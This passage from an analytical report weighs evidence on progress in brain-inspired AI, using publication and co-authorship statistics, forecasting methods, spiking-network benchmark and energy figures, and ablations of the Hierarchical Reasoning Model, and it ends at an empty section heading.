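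These results fit the view that neuroscience's relative importance to AI has been falling, but they probably exaggerate the fall. An idea stops collecting citations once it is standard, so people who use convolution rarely cite Hubel and Wiesel. This is another form of the relabelling problem. Psychology is also only a stand-in for neuroscience. Nobody seems to have published a count of citations from AI papers to neuroscience for the years since 2022. This is the most serious gap in the publication data, because such a count would come closest to measuring what AI takes from research on the brain. Producing one should be feasible, since OpenAlex already labels papers by topic.

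### Papers on spiking and neuromorphic methods

Counting papers on a particular brain-inspired method avoids the problem of direction, because most people who write such papers are trying to build something. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) charts yearly publications on spiking networks since 2000 in two databases, OpenAlex and Dimensions. The counts rise markedly in both from about 2016, as they do in a narrower search that adds the keyword "bio-inspired".

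Data for testing these systems has grown as well. Neuromorphic datasets include recordings from dynamic vision sensors, cameras whose pixels send a signal only when the light on them changes. *LAND* (2026), a study of how researchers use such datasets, found that their number has grown almost exponentially since 2021, with a matching rise in papers that cite them. There are on average 14 citing papers for each new dataset, a ratio that has stayed fairly steady for ten years. This is a little discouraging, because the ratio should rise if researchers were settling on a few shared tests. Shared tests would make results from different groups easier to compare.

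The timing of the increase also suggests that papers on spiking networks might have multiplied simply because AI papers in general did. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it examined, and attributed this to deep learning, larger datasets and open data.

### Dividing by the size of the field

A forecaster has to divide a topic's count by the size of the field to separate the topic's growth from the field's. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, a factor of 2.28. If submissions on spiking networks doubled over the same years, their share of the conference fell by about 12% (2 / 2.28 = 0.88). A topic had to grow by 17.9% a year to keep its share. Tekin and Dener's papers grew by 11.5%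 a year from 2020 to 2023, which would have been too slow to keep up.

The result depends on what counts as the field. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, put the growth of all scientific publishing at roughly 2% a year. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the monthly number of AI preprints was doubling about every 23 months. For a topic that doubles in five years, these choices give:

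| What stands for the field | Growth of the field in five years | Change in the topic's share |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific papers, at 2% a year | 1.10 times | up 81% |
| NeurIPS submissions, 2020 to 2025 | 2.28 times | down 12% |
| AI preprints, doubling every 23 months | 6.10 times | down 67% |

An advocate can therefore say that the topic is booming and a skeptic that it is collapsing, and both can be right about the arithmetic. For a comparison with mainstream deep learning, the field should be AI research, so the NeurIPS figure or the preprint figure is the better choice. (The preprint rate describes growth up to about 2022 and may not have continued.)

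However, a method's share can fall without its progress slowing. The raw count is a better guide to how fast the method is improving, while the share is more useful for judging its gap to the mainstream.

### Who writes with whom

Advocates of NeuroAI often blame slow progress on a shortage of people who know both fields, so co-authorship is worth measuring. The most detailed attempt is a 2023 study by Fontaine and colleagues, which covers 829,317 papers without AI terms and 26,374 with them, all from 1970 to 2019.

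Fontaine and colleagues first ranked the disciplines that each of the two groups of papers cited in each year, and measured how similar the two rankings were on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity rose almost in a straight line over the whole period. They did the same for the disciplines that cited each group. That similarity stayed very low until 1987 and has climbed since. On this measure, AI work became more and more integrated into neuroscience.

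The integration was only partial. AI papers also drew heavily on a distinct set of sources, such as computer science, statistics and engineering, which moved further from what other neuroscientists read after the late 1980s. Physiology, an old foundation of brain science, ranked lower among the AI papers' sources from the 2000s. About a third of all the AI work appeared in 23 of the 421 journals.

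Of the 886,074 scientists studied, about a fifth had at least one paper involving AI, but only 5,400 had AI in at least half of their papers. Most of these 5,400 came from computer science and engineering, and fewer than half had published in the core neuroscience disciplines. The other scientists with AI papers had backgrounds much like those of neuroscientists with none.

Fontaine and colleagues then asked whether AI users and non-users write papers together as often as chance would predict. They shuffled the links of the co-author network at random 100 times, while keeping each person's number of links the same, and compared the real number of links between the two groups with the shuffled ones:

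z = (observed links − average shuffled links) / standard deviation of shuffled links

If the shuffled networks had 1,000 such links on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and the real network had 900, z would be about −3.3. The actual score was below zero in every period, though it fell until about 2015 and then began to rise. AI users mostly wrote with other AI users, so they stayed socially separate even as their citations became more like everyone else's.

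The evidence for the separation looks solid, but the evidence that it widened is weaker. A z-score moves further from zero as a network grows, even if the proportions stay the same. With 100 times as many links, the standard deviation would typically be only about ten times as large, so the same 10% shortfall would give a score of −33. The enormous growth of neuroscience between 1970 and 2015 could therefore explain some of the decline. The study also ends in 2019 and leaves out the conferences where AI researchers and neuroscientists might be most likely to meet.

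### How far AI work travels within neuroscience

In a follow-up, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) asked how far AI papers spread after publication. A language model converted the title and abstract of each of 855,691 papers into 768 numbers, and another program reduced these to a two-dimensional map on which papers with similar vocabulary lie close together. The map has nine clusters. A small one on the mathematical foundations of neural networks contains 22.5% of the AI papers. Another, on brain networks and disorders such as epilepsy, covers a much larger area and contains 36.1%.

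For each paper, Fontaine measured the distances d on the map to the N papers that cite it, and combined them into a radius:

r = √(Σ d² / N)

He divided this by the distance to the farthest paper on the map, so a result near 1 means the work reached distant subfields. If a paper has two citations, from distances of 3 and 4, and the farthest paper is 10 away, the result is 3.5 / 10 = 0.35. Since the 1990s, AI papers have mostly had a smaller radius than other papers, and their radius dropped sharply between 2014 and 2016, as deep learning was spreading through the sciences. In most clusters, AI papers got most of their citations from within the same cluster. AI terms also moved from the center to the edge of each cluster's vocabulary.

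Fontaine concludes that neuroscientists can apply AI almost anywhere, but that each application is specific to its problem. For example, a model trained to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease can't simply be reused for Parkinson's. The exact distances on the map may be unreliable, because flattening it lost a lot of information. On average, a paper kept only 10.8% of its 100 nearest neighbors, though Fontaine's further tests suggest that the broad themes survived.

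For brain-inspired AI, the more important limitation is that the map contains only neuroscience journals. If a paper from the mathematical cluster gave engineers a better learning rule, and a hundred papers at AI conferences cited it, none of those citations would appear in the study, and the paper could still look like part of an isolated specialty. So the study provides evidence about how AI tools spread among brain scientists, but almost none about how ideas from neuroscience spread into AI.

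In *The evolving landscape of neuroscience*, Mario Senden of Maastricht University mapped the field by sorting nearly half a million abstracts from 1999 to 2023 into 175 clusters. None of the clusters is organized around a theory, as The Transmitter's *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience* (2026) points out. Predictive coding, which gave AI a family of learning rules, is a common subject of experiments but has no research community of its own in the map. A forecaster who wanted to count the neuroscience papers behind those rules would have to gather them from many clusters.

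### Whether mixed teams predict later advances

If joint work between neuroscientists and engineers leads to better AI, a rise in mixed teams would be an early sign of progress. The evidence for this is thin. *Self-sustaining fields literature review*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes an analysis of co-author networks in new fields. Very young fields tend to consist of separate groups working in parallel. In fields that later succeed, these groups grow and merge into one connected cluster.

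However, merging may be a result of growth. As people in any network gain more links, its separate pieces tend to join, whether or not the work is good. Krenn and colleagues saw this in a network of concepts from AI papers, which had 19 separate pieces in 2001 and was nearly all one piece by 2019. A fair test would compare fields of similar size, including ones that later failed, to see whether those that merged earlier did better.

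The network scientist Brian Uzzi and colleagues made the related claim that papers with unusual combinations of sources have more impact. That would favor NeuroAI, since a paper that cites both a physiology journal and a machine-learning conference is unusual. But when Klavans and Boyack repeated the work, they found that most of the effect came from a few extremely influential journals. A paper that combines neuroscience with computer science might do well because it cites *Nature*, and the combination itself might add little. In response, Klavans and Boyack tested papers in top journals as a predictor of growth, which helped somewhat.

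None of this rules out a benefit from mixed teams. The method that slows forgetting in neural networks by protecting important weights came from DeepMind, where neuroscientists and engineers worked together. But a forecaster can't yet quantify how much a hundred more joint papers would raise the odds of an advance, and should probably give co-authorship little weight.

### Forecasting which topics will grow

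Researchers have had more success in predicting where papers will appear next. Klavans and colleagues used citations to sort 38.7 million papers from Scopus into 91,726 "research communities", each focused on a narrow problem. They measured a community by its share of the world's papers, which takes care of the denominator. If its highest share so far was S_P, in year P, and its share in the target year T is S_T, then its yearly growth is

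g = (S_T / S_P)^(1/(T − P)) − 1

The target year is three years after the forecast, and growth above 8% a year counts as exceptional. A community that rises from 2.0 to 2.6 papers per 10,000 in those three years qualifies because it grows by 9.1% a year, while a rise to 2.4 falls short at 6.3% a year.

They tested ten indicators and kept four: how recent the community's papers are, how recently its share peaked, how many of its papers are in the top 250 journals, and whether its authors have begun to cite newer work. The recency of the papers had the most weight. The size of the community added almost nothing.

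Klavans and colleagues scored the forecasts as meteorologists score storm warnings, with the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Their target was a CSI of 25%, about the standard for predicting a major storm three days ahead. In computing technology, 172 of 3,261 communities, or 5.3%, grew exceptionally after 2014. Of the method's roughly 260 forecasts, 111 were right. That gives a precision of 43%, eight times the precision of picking at random, and a CSI of about 35%. Eight of the ten most confident forecasts in computing came true, including one for the internet of things, which grew by 54.8% a year. They had set the weights using the same years, so the test wasn't fully independent, but with only four weights fitted to more than 160,000 cases, chance is unlikely to explain much of the result.

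In a later study, Boyack raised the accuracy score from 32.2 to 39.6, mainly by smoothing the indicators over time and choosing the best two for each of 26 fields.

The method is least reliable for the topics that matter most here. The 35% applies only to communities with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. When Klavans and colleagues included smaller ones, the overall score was below 25% in every year, and a new brain-inspired method usually starts small. The forecasting method would also miss revivals. Among larger communities, 17.9% of those at their peak in 2013 went on to exceptional growth, compared with four of the 13,150 whose peak was more than five years earlier. A forecaster using this method would probably have predicted no exceptional growth for convolutional networks during the 23 years before they succeeded. Klavans and colleagues recommend a forecast horizon of three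 to four years.

Their forecasts for 2018 show another limit. The top ten in AI and related applications include generative adversarial networks, image captioning, word embedding and convolutional neural networks, but not spiking networks or transformers. Transformers were a year old at the time and would soon dominate the field.

In a 2022 paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, Krenn and colleagues predict combinations of ideas instead of the size of topics. They extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers and linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract. The task was to rank unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked one, three or five years later. Of the ten methods tested, the best combined machine learning with hand-designed features, such as how many links a concept already has and how many neighbors a pair shares.

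AUC measured success as the chance that a pair that becomes linked ranks above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. The best methods reached up to 93% for a first link and over 99.5% for pairs that at least three papers later combined.

These figures are less impressive than they seem, because only 1% to 3% of the pairs became linked. If 20 of 1,000 pairs become linked, a method with an AUC of 93% might identify 17 of them but wrongly flag 15% of the other 980 pairs, or 147. Only about one in ten of the flagged pairs would be correct, and the CSI would be about 10%, though the method would still be useful for shortening a reading list.

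A new link also shows only that somebody wrote about two ideas together. The method could correctly predict that "spiking neural network" and "language model" would appear in the same abstract, even though the resulting system might not work. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), a follow-up, comes closer to what a forecaster wants by predicting which pairs will attract many citations. Its model, trained on data from 2016 and tested on data from 2019, reached an AUC of 94.8%. But citations measure attention, and a method can attract attention without ever catching up with the mainstream.

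### What paper counts leave out

A yearly count of papers gives a prize-winning paper the same weight as one that nobody reads. In 2025 NeurIPS gave its Sejnowski–Hinton Prize to a 2016 paper on feedback alignment, in which the error signal travels back through fixed random connections instead of an exact mirror image of the forward ones. NeurIPS (2025) calls it the first biologically plausible solution to the problem of needing that mirror image. The count also includes papers with made-up references. Jessica reports in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, that at least 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 cited a source that doesn't exist. That is about 1% of the 5,290 accepted, and it suggests that software is now helping to produce some of the growth in papers.

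Unpublished company work is a larger gap in these counts. Frank reports in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that industry labs have been overtaking universities as the central hubs of AI research, and companies don't have to publish. If a company found a learning rule from the brain that halved the cost of training, it would have a strong reason to keep it secret. The number of papers on brain-inspired AI might even fall as the field's best researchers stopped publishing.

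Authors can also add a fashionable word such as "neuromorphic" to an abstract without changing the research. A forecaster can reduce this problem by having readers check a random sample of abstracts each year for a specific feature borrowed from the brain, such as spikes or a local learning rule. If the share of abstracts with that feature falls while the number of papers rises, some of the growth comes only from the change in labels.

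## Benchmark scores over time: spiking networks as the test case

Benchmark scores, unlike paper counts, can show whether this year's methods work better than last year's, as long as researchers keep running the same test. Among brain-inspired methods, spiking neural networks have the longest run of comparable scores, most of them on ImageNet. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of 50,000 pictures it wasn't trained on for which the network's first guess is right. This is stricter than the top-5 measure used for equilibrium propagation.

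### ImageNet scores since 2021

Most of the earlier scores below come from a comparison in *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The two highest come from *QKFormer* (2024) and *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which describes the third version of the Spike-driven Transformer. The last column compares each network with Swin, a mainstream vision transformer from 2021 with 88 million parameters and 84.5% accuracy (15.5% error).

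| Year | Network | Parameters (millions) | Time steps | Accuracy | Error | Points behind Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SEW-ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 4 | 67.04% | 32.96% | 17.46 |
| 2021 | MS-ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 6 | 69.42% | 30.58% | 15.08 |
| 2023 | Spikformer | 66.3 | 4 | 74.81% | 25.19% | 9.69 |
| 2023 | Spike-driven Transformer | about 66 | 4 | 77.07% | 22.93% | 7.43 |
| 2023 | Spikingformer | about 66 | 4 | 77.64% | 22.36% | 6.86 |
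| 2024 | QKFormer | 65.0 | 4 | 85.65% | 14.35% | 1.15 ahead |
| 2024 | Spike-driven Transformer V3 | 173 | 1 in training, more when running | 86.2% | 13.8% | 1.70 ahead |

The jump in 2024 came with hierarchical designs, which, like Swin, start with a fine grid of image patches and merge them into coarser ones. Spiking networks passed Swin about three years after it appeared, but their true lag behind mainstream networks is longer, because larger mainstream networks trained on extra images already scored higher than Swin in 2021.

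This also isn't parity in the strict sense, which requires equal computing resources. During training, a spiking network that runs for several time steps has to store every neuron's state at every step. Yao and colleagues note that training a spiking version of ResNet-19, a standard network, with ten time steps takes about 20 times as much memory as training the original.

### How far the trend line moves

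Error is a better quantity to extrapolate than accuracy, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. A simple model assumes that the error shrinks by the same factor f every year,

E(t) = E(0) × f^t

and finds f by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the error. The lowest errors in the table for each year are 30.58% in 2021, 22.36% in 2023 and 13.8% in 2024. The fitted error falls by 22% a year and would reach 7.2% in 2027. With so few points, each one has a large influence:

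| Points used | Yearly fall in error | Forecast error in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 22% | 7.2% |
| Without 2021 | 38% | 3.2% |
| Without 2023 | 23% | 6.2% |
| Without 2024 | 14% | 12.0% |

The highest forecast is almost four times the lowest. The lowest is probably impossible because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. The same calculation at the end of 2023 would have given an expected error of about 19% for 2024, but spiking networks reached 14%.

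Size also accounts for much of the trend. The 2021 networks have about 22 million parameters, while the 2024 record holder has 173 million. Yao and colleagues also trained a version with 19 million, which reached 79.8% accuracy. The error fell by 13% a year from MS-ResNet-34 to this smaller network, compared with 23% a year to the large one. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the improvement came with the larger network. The 2021 designs also had deeper versions, so a table of each year's best results would start from a lower error and show slower progress.

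Differences in training add to the problem. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, retrained eight spiking transformers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with nearly all settings the same. The published scores had ranged from 78.2% to 86.0%, while the retrained ones ranged from 77.0% to 80.6%, less than half the spread. SpikingResformer, which had the highest published score, lost 6.5 points, mainly because its designers had first trained it on other data and Shen and colleagues did not.

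On ImageNet they compared only Spikformer and a compact version of QKFormer, which scored 73.69% and 73.88%, whereas the published scores of the full-size networks are almost 11 points apart. QKFormer's design may still help, since the compact version is smaller and the shared training script left out the adjustments that suit it. But a forecaster who reads every new record as a better architecture will overestimate how fast architectures improve. The choice of neuron can matter as much as the architecture. When Shen and colleagues let Spikformer learn how fast its neurons leak, which adds a single parameter to the neuron model, its accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 rose from 95.12% to 96.06%, a larger gain than they got by replacing Spikformer with the first Spike-driven Transformer.

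### Integer training and real spikes

The highest score in the table has a more serious problem, because the network arguably wasn't spiking when it learned. To save memory, Yao and colleagues don't simulate spikes during training. Instead, each neuron outputs a whole number from 0 to D, the number of spikes it would fire in D time steps, and the network divides this count by D to get a firing rate. When the trained network runs on a spiking chip, it turns each count back into spikes. If D is 4, a count of 3 becomes three spikes followed by a silent step.

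The two forms give exactly the same result for an ordinary layer. If a connection has a weight of 0.5 and the neuron's count is 3, the integer version computes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the spiking version gets 1.5 by adding 0.5 three times.

Attention is different because it multiplies activities by one another. Every patch of the picture has a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies queries by keys to measure how relevant the patches are to each other, then multiplies the result by the values. Suppose D is 2, and a query and a key both have a count of 2. The integer product is 2 × 2 = 4. With real spikes, each of the two time steps contributes 1 × 1, for a total of 2. The integer version is larger because it also multiplies the query's first spike by the key's second, and the query's second by the key's first. A spiking chip doesn't multiply these pairs, since the spikes occur at different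 times.

In October 2026, Xue, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Time-Aligned Spiking Self-Attention*, worked out the consequences of this mismatch. Leaving out constant factors, training computes

Σ Q_i K_j V_k, summed over all combinations of time steps i, j and k

while the running network computes

Σ Q_d K_d V_d, summed over single time steps d.

With four time steps, the first sum has 64 terms and the second has four. The extra terms can only add to the total, so the neurons that receive the output of attention get much less input from real spikes than they got in training, and many fire too little.

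Xue and colleagues trained a small network of this design, with 5.11 million parameters, and ran the same weights with integers and with spikes. On ImageNet it scored 75.41% with integers and 47.62% with spikes, a drop of about 27.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 the gap grew from zero with one step, where the two sums are identical, to 7.5 points with two steps and 27 with four. A related design that trains on the counts without dividing by D lost less than two points with four steps.

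The correction has two parts. First, during training, the network rebuilds the individual spikes from each count, computes attention separately for each time step, and adds up the results. The steps don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process them at the same time, and training is only 5.4% slower than with integer attention. Second, each attention block learns one extra number that rescales its output to make up for the missing terms. The corrected network scored 74.59% with integers and 74.53% with spikes, a gap of 0.06 points. On CIFAR-100, rebuilding the spikes raised the spiking score from 53.8% to 81.0%, and the learned rescaling added another 1.4 points.

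The finding doesn't show that the published 86.2% is wrong. Xue and colleagues tested a much smaller network that they had trained themselves, and on ImageNet they trained each version only once. Three of the seven researchers also worked on QKFormer, a competing design. Still, Yao and colleagues used linear layers to argue that integers and spikes are equivalent, and attention is not a linear layer. Until someone runs the large networks with real spikes, 86.2% is best treated as an integer network's score, which may or may not hold with spikes.

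This mismatch hardly affects the headline trend. QKFormer trains on spikes, so it can't have the mismatch, and using its 14.35% error in place of 13.8% moves the 2027 forecast only from 7.2% to 7.6%. The mismatch matters more for the estimate of progress at a fixed size, which relied on a small network from Yao and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues reached 75.53% accuracy in 2026 with 16.8 million parameters, but their result doesn't easily replace the earlier one, because their neuron also trains on counts divided by D and they derive its spiking form only for linear layers.

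The corrected network is a better data point. It has less than a third of the 16.8 million parameters of an improved Spikingformer, but matches its accuracy of 74.35%. If that older network dates from 2023, the number of parameters needed for this accuracy has shrunk by a factor of about 1.5 a year. This progress, measured with real spikes, is slower than the headline scores suggest.

### Language models converted from Qwen

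The best-known language results come from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which starts from models that others have trained. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They replaced its attention with forms that need less computation and continued training on about 150 billion tokens (pieces of words), roughly 2% of what training from scratch would take. The converted model kept nearly 90% of the original's performance. That figure is for a version without spikes, which computes with ordinary floating-point numbers. When Pan and colleagues switched on the spikes and rounded the weights to eight bits, the average score fell by about another 2%.

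In the successor, *SpikingBrain2.0*, which appeared in April 2026, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) began with Qwen3-4B and changed the attention in 35 of its 36 layers. In 26 of them, attention now compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, and in the other nine it looks up only the most relevant blocks. They then trained the new network to imitate the original's final predictions and the output of each layer. After 3 billion tokens, it had recovered 96% of the original's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In further stages, they trained it to handle long texts, follow instructions and reason. The conversion, including a second model that also takes images, took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours on A100s, or about nine days on 32 of them.

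The converted language model averaged 66.31 on eight tests, just over 95% of Qwen3-4B's 69.58. The gap was wider on a test of finding information in long texts, where the converted model scored 50.87 and Qwen3-4B scored 62.28. A version of the converted model with extra training in reasoning solved 33% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 77%. Training the converted model further to imitate that Qwen model raised its share to 47%.

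A converted model's score is roughly the original's score multiplied by the share that the conversion keeps. Only the second factor measures progress in brain-inspired methods. On MMLU the two generations compare as follows:

| Converted model | Original model | Original's score | Converted score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B, 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.21 | 65.84 | 89% |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B, 2026 | Qwen3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 72.45 | 68.99 | 95% |

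In this case the improvement between the two generations came from better conversion, since the second original model scored slightly lower than the first. The second conversion also needed far less data. But nearly all the knowledge behind a score of 69 came from Alibaba's training run, so the share of the original model's score that is kept and the resources conversion requires are better indicators of progress than the score itself.

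The spikes do not raise the score. Pan and colleagues round each activity to an eight-bit integer and send its binary digits one after another, with a spike for 1 and silence for 0. They describe the integers and spike trains as mathematically equivalent. In separate tests, this step lowered the average from 63.92 to 63.48. The model's most impressive speed-up is a tenfold shorter wait for the first word of an answer to a text of 4 million tokens. This comes from the form of attention that needs less computation, and it works on ordinary GPUs.

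Spiking language models that learn without such a head start do much worse. Zhou and colleagues trained one directly, and it averaged 67.5 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They list a score of 79.6 for BERT, a mainstream model from 2018. One earlier spiking model reached 76.5, but it kept some non-spiking parts. On this evidence, directly trained spiking networks are at least seven years behind in language, compared with about three on ImageNet.

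### Energy as a second yardstick

Advocates of spiking networks often care more about energy than accuracy, so a network that never sets an accuracy record could still be a success. Most published energy figures are simple estimates based on counting operations. An ordinary network does one multiplication and one addition for each connection it uses, while a spiking network does only an addition each time a spike arrives. In older chip data, a multiplication and addition together use 4.6 picojoules, and an addition alone uses 0.9. If a network runs for four time steps and its neurons fire in 20% of them on average, each connection carries an average of 0.8 spikes and uses 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 picojoules, about a sixth of what it would use in an ordinary network. The saving disappears once a connection carries more than about five spikes.

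The estimated energy use of networks with 16.8 million parameters fell sharply in 2023. Zhou and colleagues list 12.43 millijoules per picture for Spikformer and 3.90 for the first Spike-driven Transformer. Their network from 2026 needs 5.67, so estimated energy use at this size hasn't fallen since, though accuracy has risen by three points. The networks that set accuracy records use much more energy. *QKFormer* gives 113.64 millijoules for its largest network, 20 times as much as the small network from 2026, and 216.20 for Swin.

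The estimated energy saving from a spiking network depends heavily on what it is compared with. In 2025, Pan and colleagues calculated that their spikes would use 43 times less energy than 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, but only about 7 times less than 8-bit integers, which mainstream engineers also use to save energy. They based both figures on idealized chips. For the 2026 model, they designed a circuit and simulated it down to individual logic gates. At 500 megahertz it drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for an 8-bit circuit, so the advantage had shrunk to a factor of 1.9. That factor compares power, which is energy per second. The spiking circuit receives each number as a series of digits, and if it therefore takes longer to finish an answer, the energy saving is smaller or disappears.

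Counting additions leaves out the energy used to move data between memory and processor. Shen and colleagues built an energy model that includes memory access and the number of bits, and concluded that ordinary networks with low-precision numbers may match or beat spiking transformers. This is the most important objection to the energy case for spiking networks, because it compares them with efficient mainstream networks instead of inefficient ones.

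The accuracy figures next to an energy claim sometimes need checking too. Zhou and colleagues report that a spiking language model used 7% of the energy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On five question-answering tests, the spiking model averaged 29.4% and the Qwen model 33.2%. Blind guessing would score about 30%, because four of the tests are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, and the fifth asks yes-or-no questions. The spiking model also had about a quarter as many parameters, which would lower its energy use even without spiking.

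Measurements on real chips are rarer. Yao and colleagues cite Speck, a chip that combines an event camera with a spiking processor and draws 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. That is very little power, but the figure is for small networks that detect movement, and it doesn't show how much a spiking language model would save.

NeuroBench, a set of shared tests designed by university and company researchers, separates estimates from measurements. Its algorithm track scores a method on accuracy, memory, activity and number of operations, none of which requires a special chip. Its system track requires time and energy measurements from working hardware. Forecasters can make the same distinction, because an estimate could meet a target that just says "ten times less energy" years before any device does.

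#### Whether some tasks need many spikes

The estimated savings also assume that neurons can stay mostly silent. Wang (2026) tested this in *The Sparsity Ceiling* with pairs of networks that differ only in their hidden units, which are ordinary in one network and spiking in the other. During training, a penalty pushed the spiking units toward a chosen firing rate.

On small pictures of clothing, firing fell from as much as 27% to the target of 5% with no loss of accuracy compared with the unpenalized spiking network. In a recurrent network that predicts the next letter of a text, Wang asked for 10% but firing only fell from 63% to 50%. A recurrent network has to carry everything it remembers in the current state of its units, and silent units carry little information. If H units have to distinguish M possible memories, their firing rate ρ, up to one half, must satisfy

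ρ ≥ H_b⁻¹(log₂ M / H)

where H_b(ρ) is the number of bits that one unit can convey at that rate. For example, if 100 units have to hold 50 bits, each conveys at least half a bit, and so must fire at least 11% of the time. Wider networks can be quieter, and longer memories require more firing. In simple copying tasks the results followed this pattern. The rate also rose without any memory, from 9.5% to 26%, when a classifier had to distinguish 160 classes instead of 10.

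The limit did not apply to a spiking transformer, whose firing fell from 27% to 2% with almost no change in its predictions. But a transformer avoids compressing the past only by storing data for every earlier token, and neuromorphic chips have little memory. Wang concludes that spiking networks for language need either many spikes or a lot of memory, and that the clear savings are in perception with event cameras.

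The argument is plausible, but the 50% figure goes well beyond what the formula proves. To force firing that high, the task would have to fill nearly every bit of the network's state, whereas the copying tasks needed rates of only 4% to 8%. Training may have failed to find a solution with less firing. The networks were also tiny, and the energy figures were estimates. Even in the favorable case, the spiking network recognized 77% of the clothing pictures and the ordinary one 88%. The spiking network also performed almost as many operations as the ordinary one, because its first layer processed the same full picture ten times. Its fivefold energy saving came entirely from additions using less energy than the ordinary network's operations. SpikingBrain2.0 fires in about 36% of its steps, compared with 2% or 5% in these experiments.

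### Tasks that should suit a brain

Judging brain-inspired methods only on photographs and exam questions could be unfair, because these suit mainstream networks. Event cameras should suit spiking networks better, because their pixels already send something like spikes. *Breaking Global Self-Attention Bottlenecks in Transformer-based Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and Yu, 2026) reports 98.6% on a set of recorded hand gestures, which leaves little room for future scores to show a trend. On CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, the paper's network scored 84.3%, compared with 96.73% on the ordinary pictures. CIFAR10-DVS leaves more room for improvement, but the results so far don't suggest that spiking networks are better at events than at photographs.

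Shen and colleagues conclude that current spiking transformers are also weak at modelling time and rely heavily on the convolutional layers at their input. This is disappointing, because a spiking neuron carries a trace of the past in its membrane potential, and working in time is the method's main difference from the mainstream. Researchers test this ability by feeding a picture to the network piece by piece, so that it has to remember the beginning when it reaches the end. The best mainstream network that Shen and colleagues list correctly classifies 84.86% of CIFAR-10 pictures in this form.

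The leading spiking language model still forgets, although continual learning is another area where a brain-inspired method should have an advantage. Pan and colleagues found that further training on general and long texts badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Even after they trained it to follow instructions again, it scored 68.76 on a test of that ability, compared with 80.96 for the original Qwen model. The change of architecture may account for some of the loss, so this isn't a clean test of forgetting, but it does suggest that adding spikes to a transformer doesn't give it the brain's ability to retain earlier learning.

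The evidence on learning from few examples is similar. SpikingBrain2.0 needed only 14 billion tokens before its instruction training, but it started from the results of a far larger training run. A spiking language model that Zhou and colleagues trained directly seems to need a great deal of text. Its score on the question-answering tests rose 0.4 points with 2.5 times as many parameters and 5.7 points with five times as much text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which learned to solve its puzzles from about a thousand examples, is more promising, though its brain-inspired hierarchy seems to have contributed little.

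NeuroBench includes a task that combines both abilities. A network first learns to recognize a set of spoken words, then has to learn new ones from a few recordings each while still recognizing the old ones. Scores on such a task would be more relevant than ImageNet scores to the claim that AI can be improved by studying how brains learn. Converting a mainstream model into a spiking network wouldn't be enough to do the task, because the network has to keep learning after conversion.

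## Controlled comparisons: what the brain-inspired part adds

A benchmark score reflects a whole system, including its training data, learning rule and any test-time tricks, so we need ablations to show what a brain-inspired part contributes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the small puzzle-solving network with a fast and a slow module, is a good first case because its designers released their code and several groups have since analyzed its components.

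### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

HRM's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid.

The fast module L and the slow module H are both four-layer transformers, and each keeps its own state, z_L or z_H. With x for the puzzle, they update as follows:

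z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

In HRM, the fast module updates twice, then the slow module updates once. In one pass, the network runs this cycle twice and then reads an answer from the slow state. Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary recurrent network settles too early, after which further steps change almost nothing. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new context, which restarts its computation.

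HRM repeats this whole process in an outer loop of up to 16 passes. Each pass produces a complete answer and a score used to decide whether to stop. If HRM continues, both states carry over to the next pass. During training, the program computes the loss and adjusts the weights after every pass, so the network learns to improve on its earlier answers.

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) lists 21.0%, about half that, for Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer of the same size. But HRM had two modules as well as an outer loop with a stopping rule, so the comparison can't show which of them raised the score.

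### What ARC Prize found

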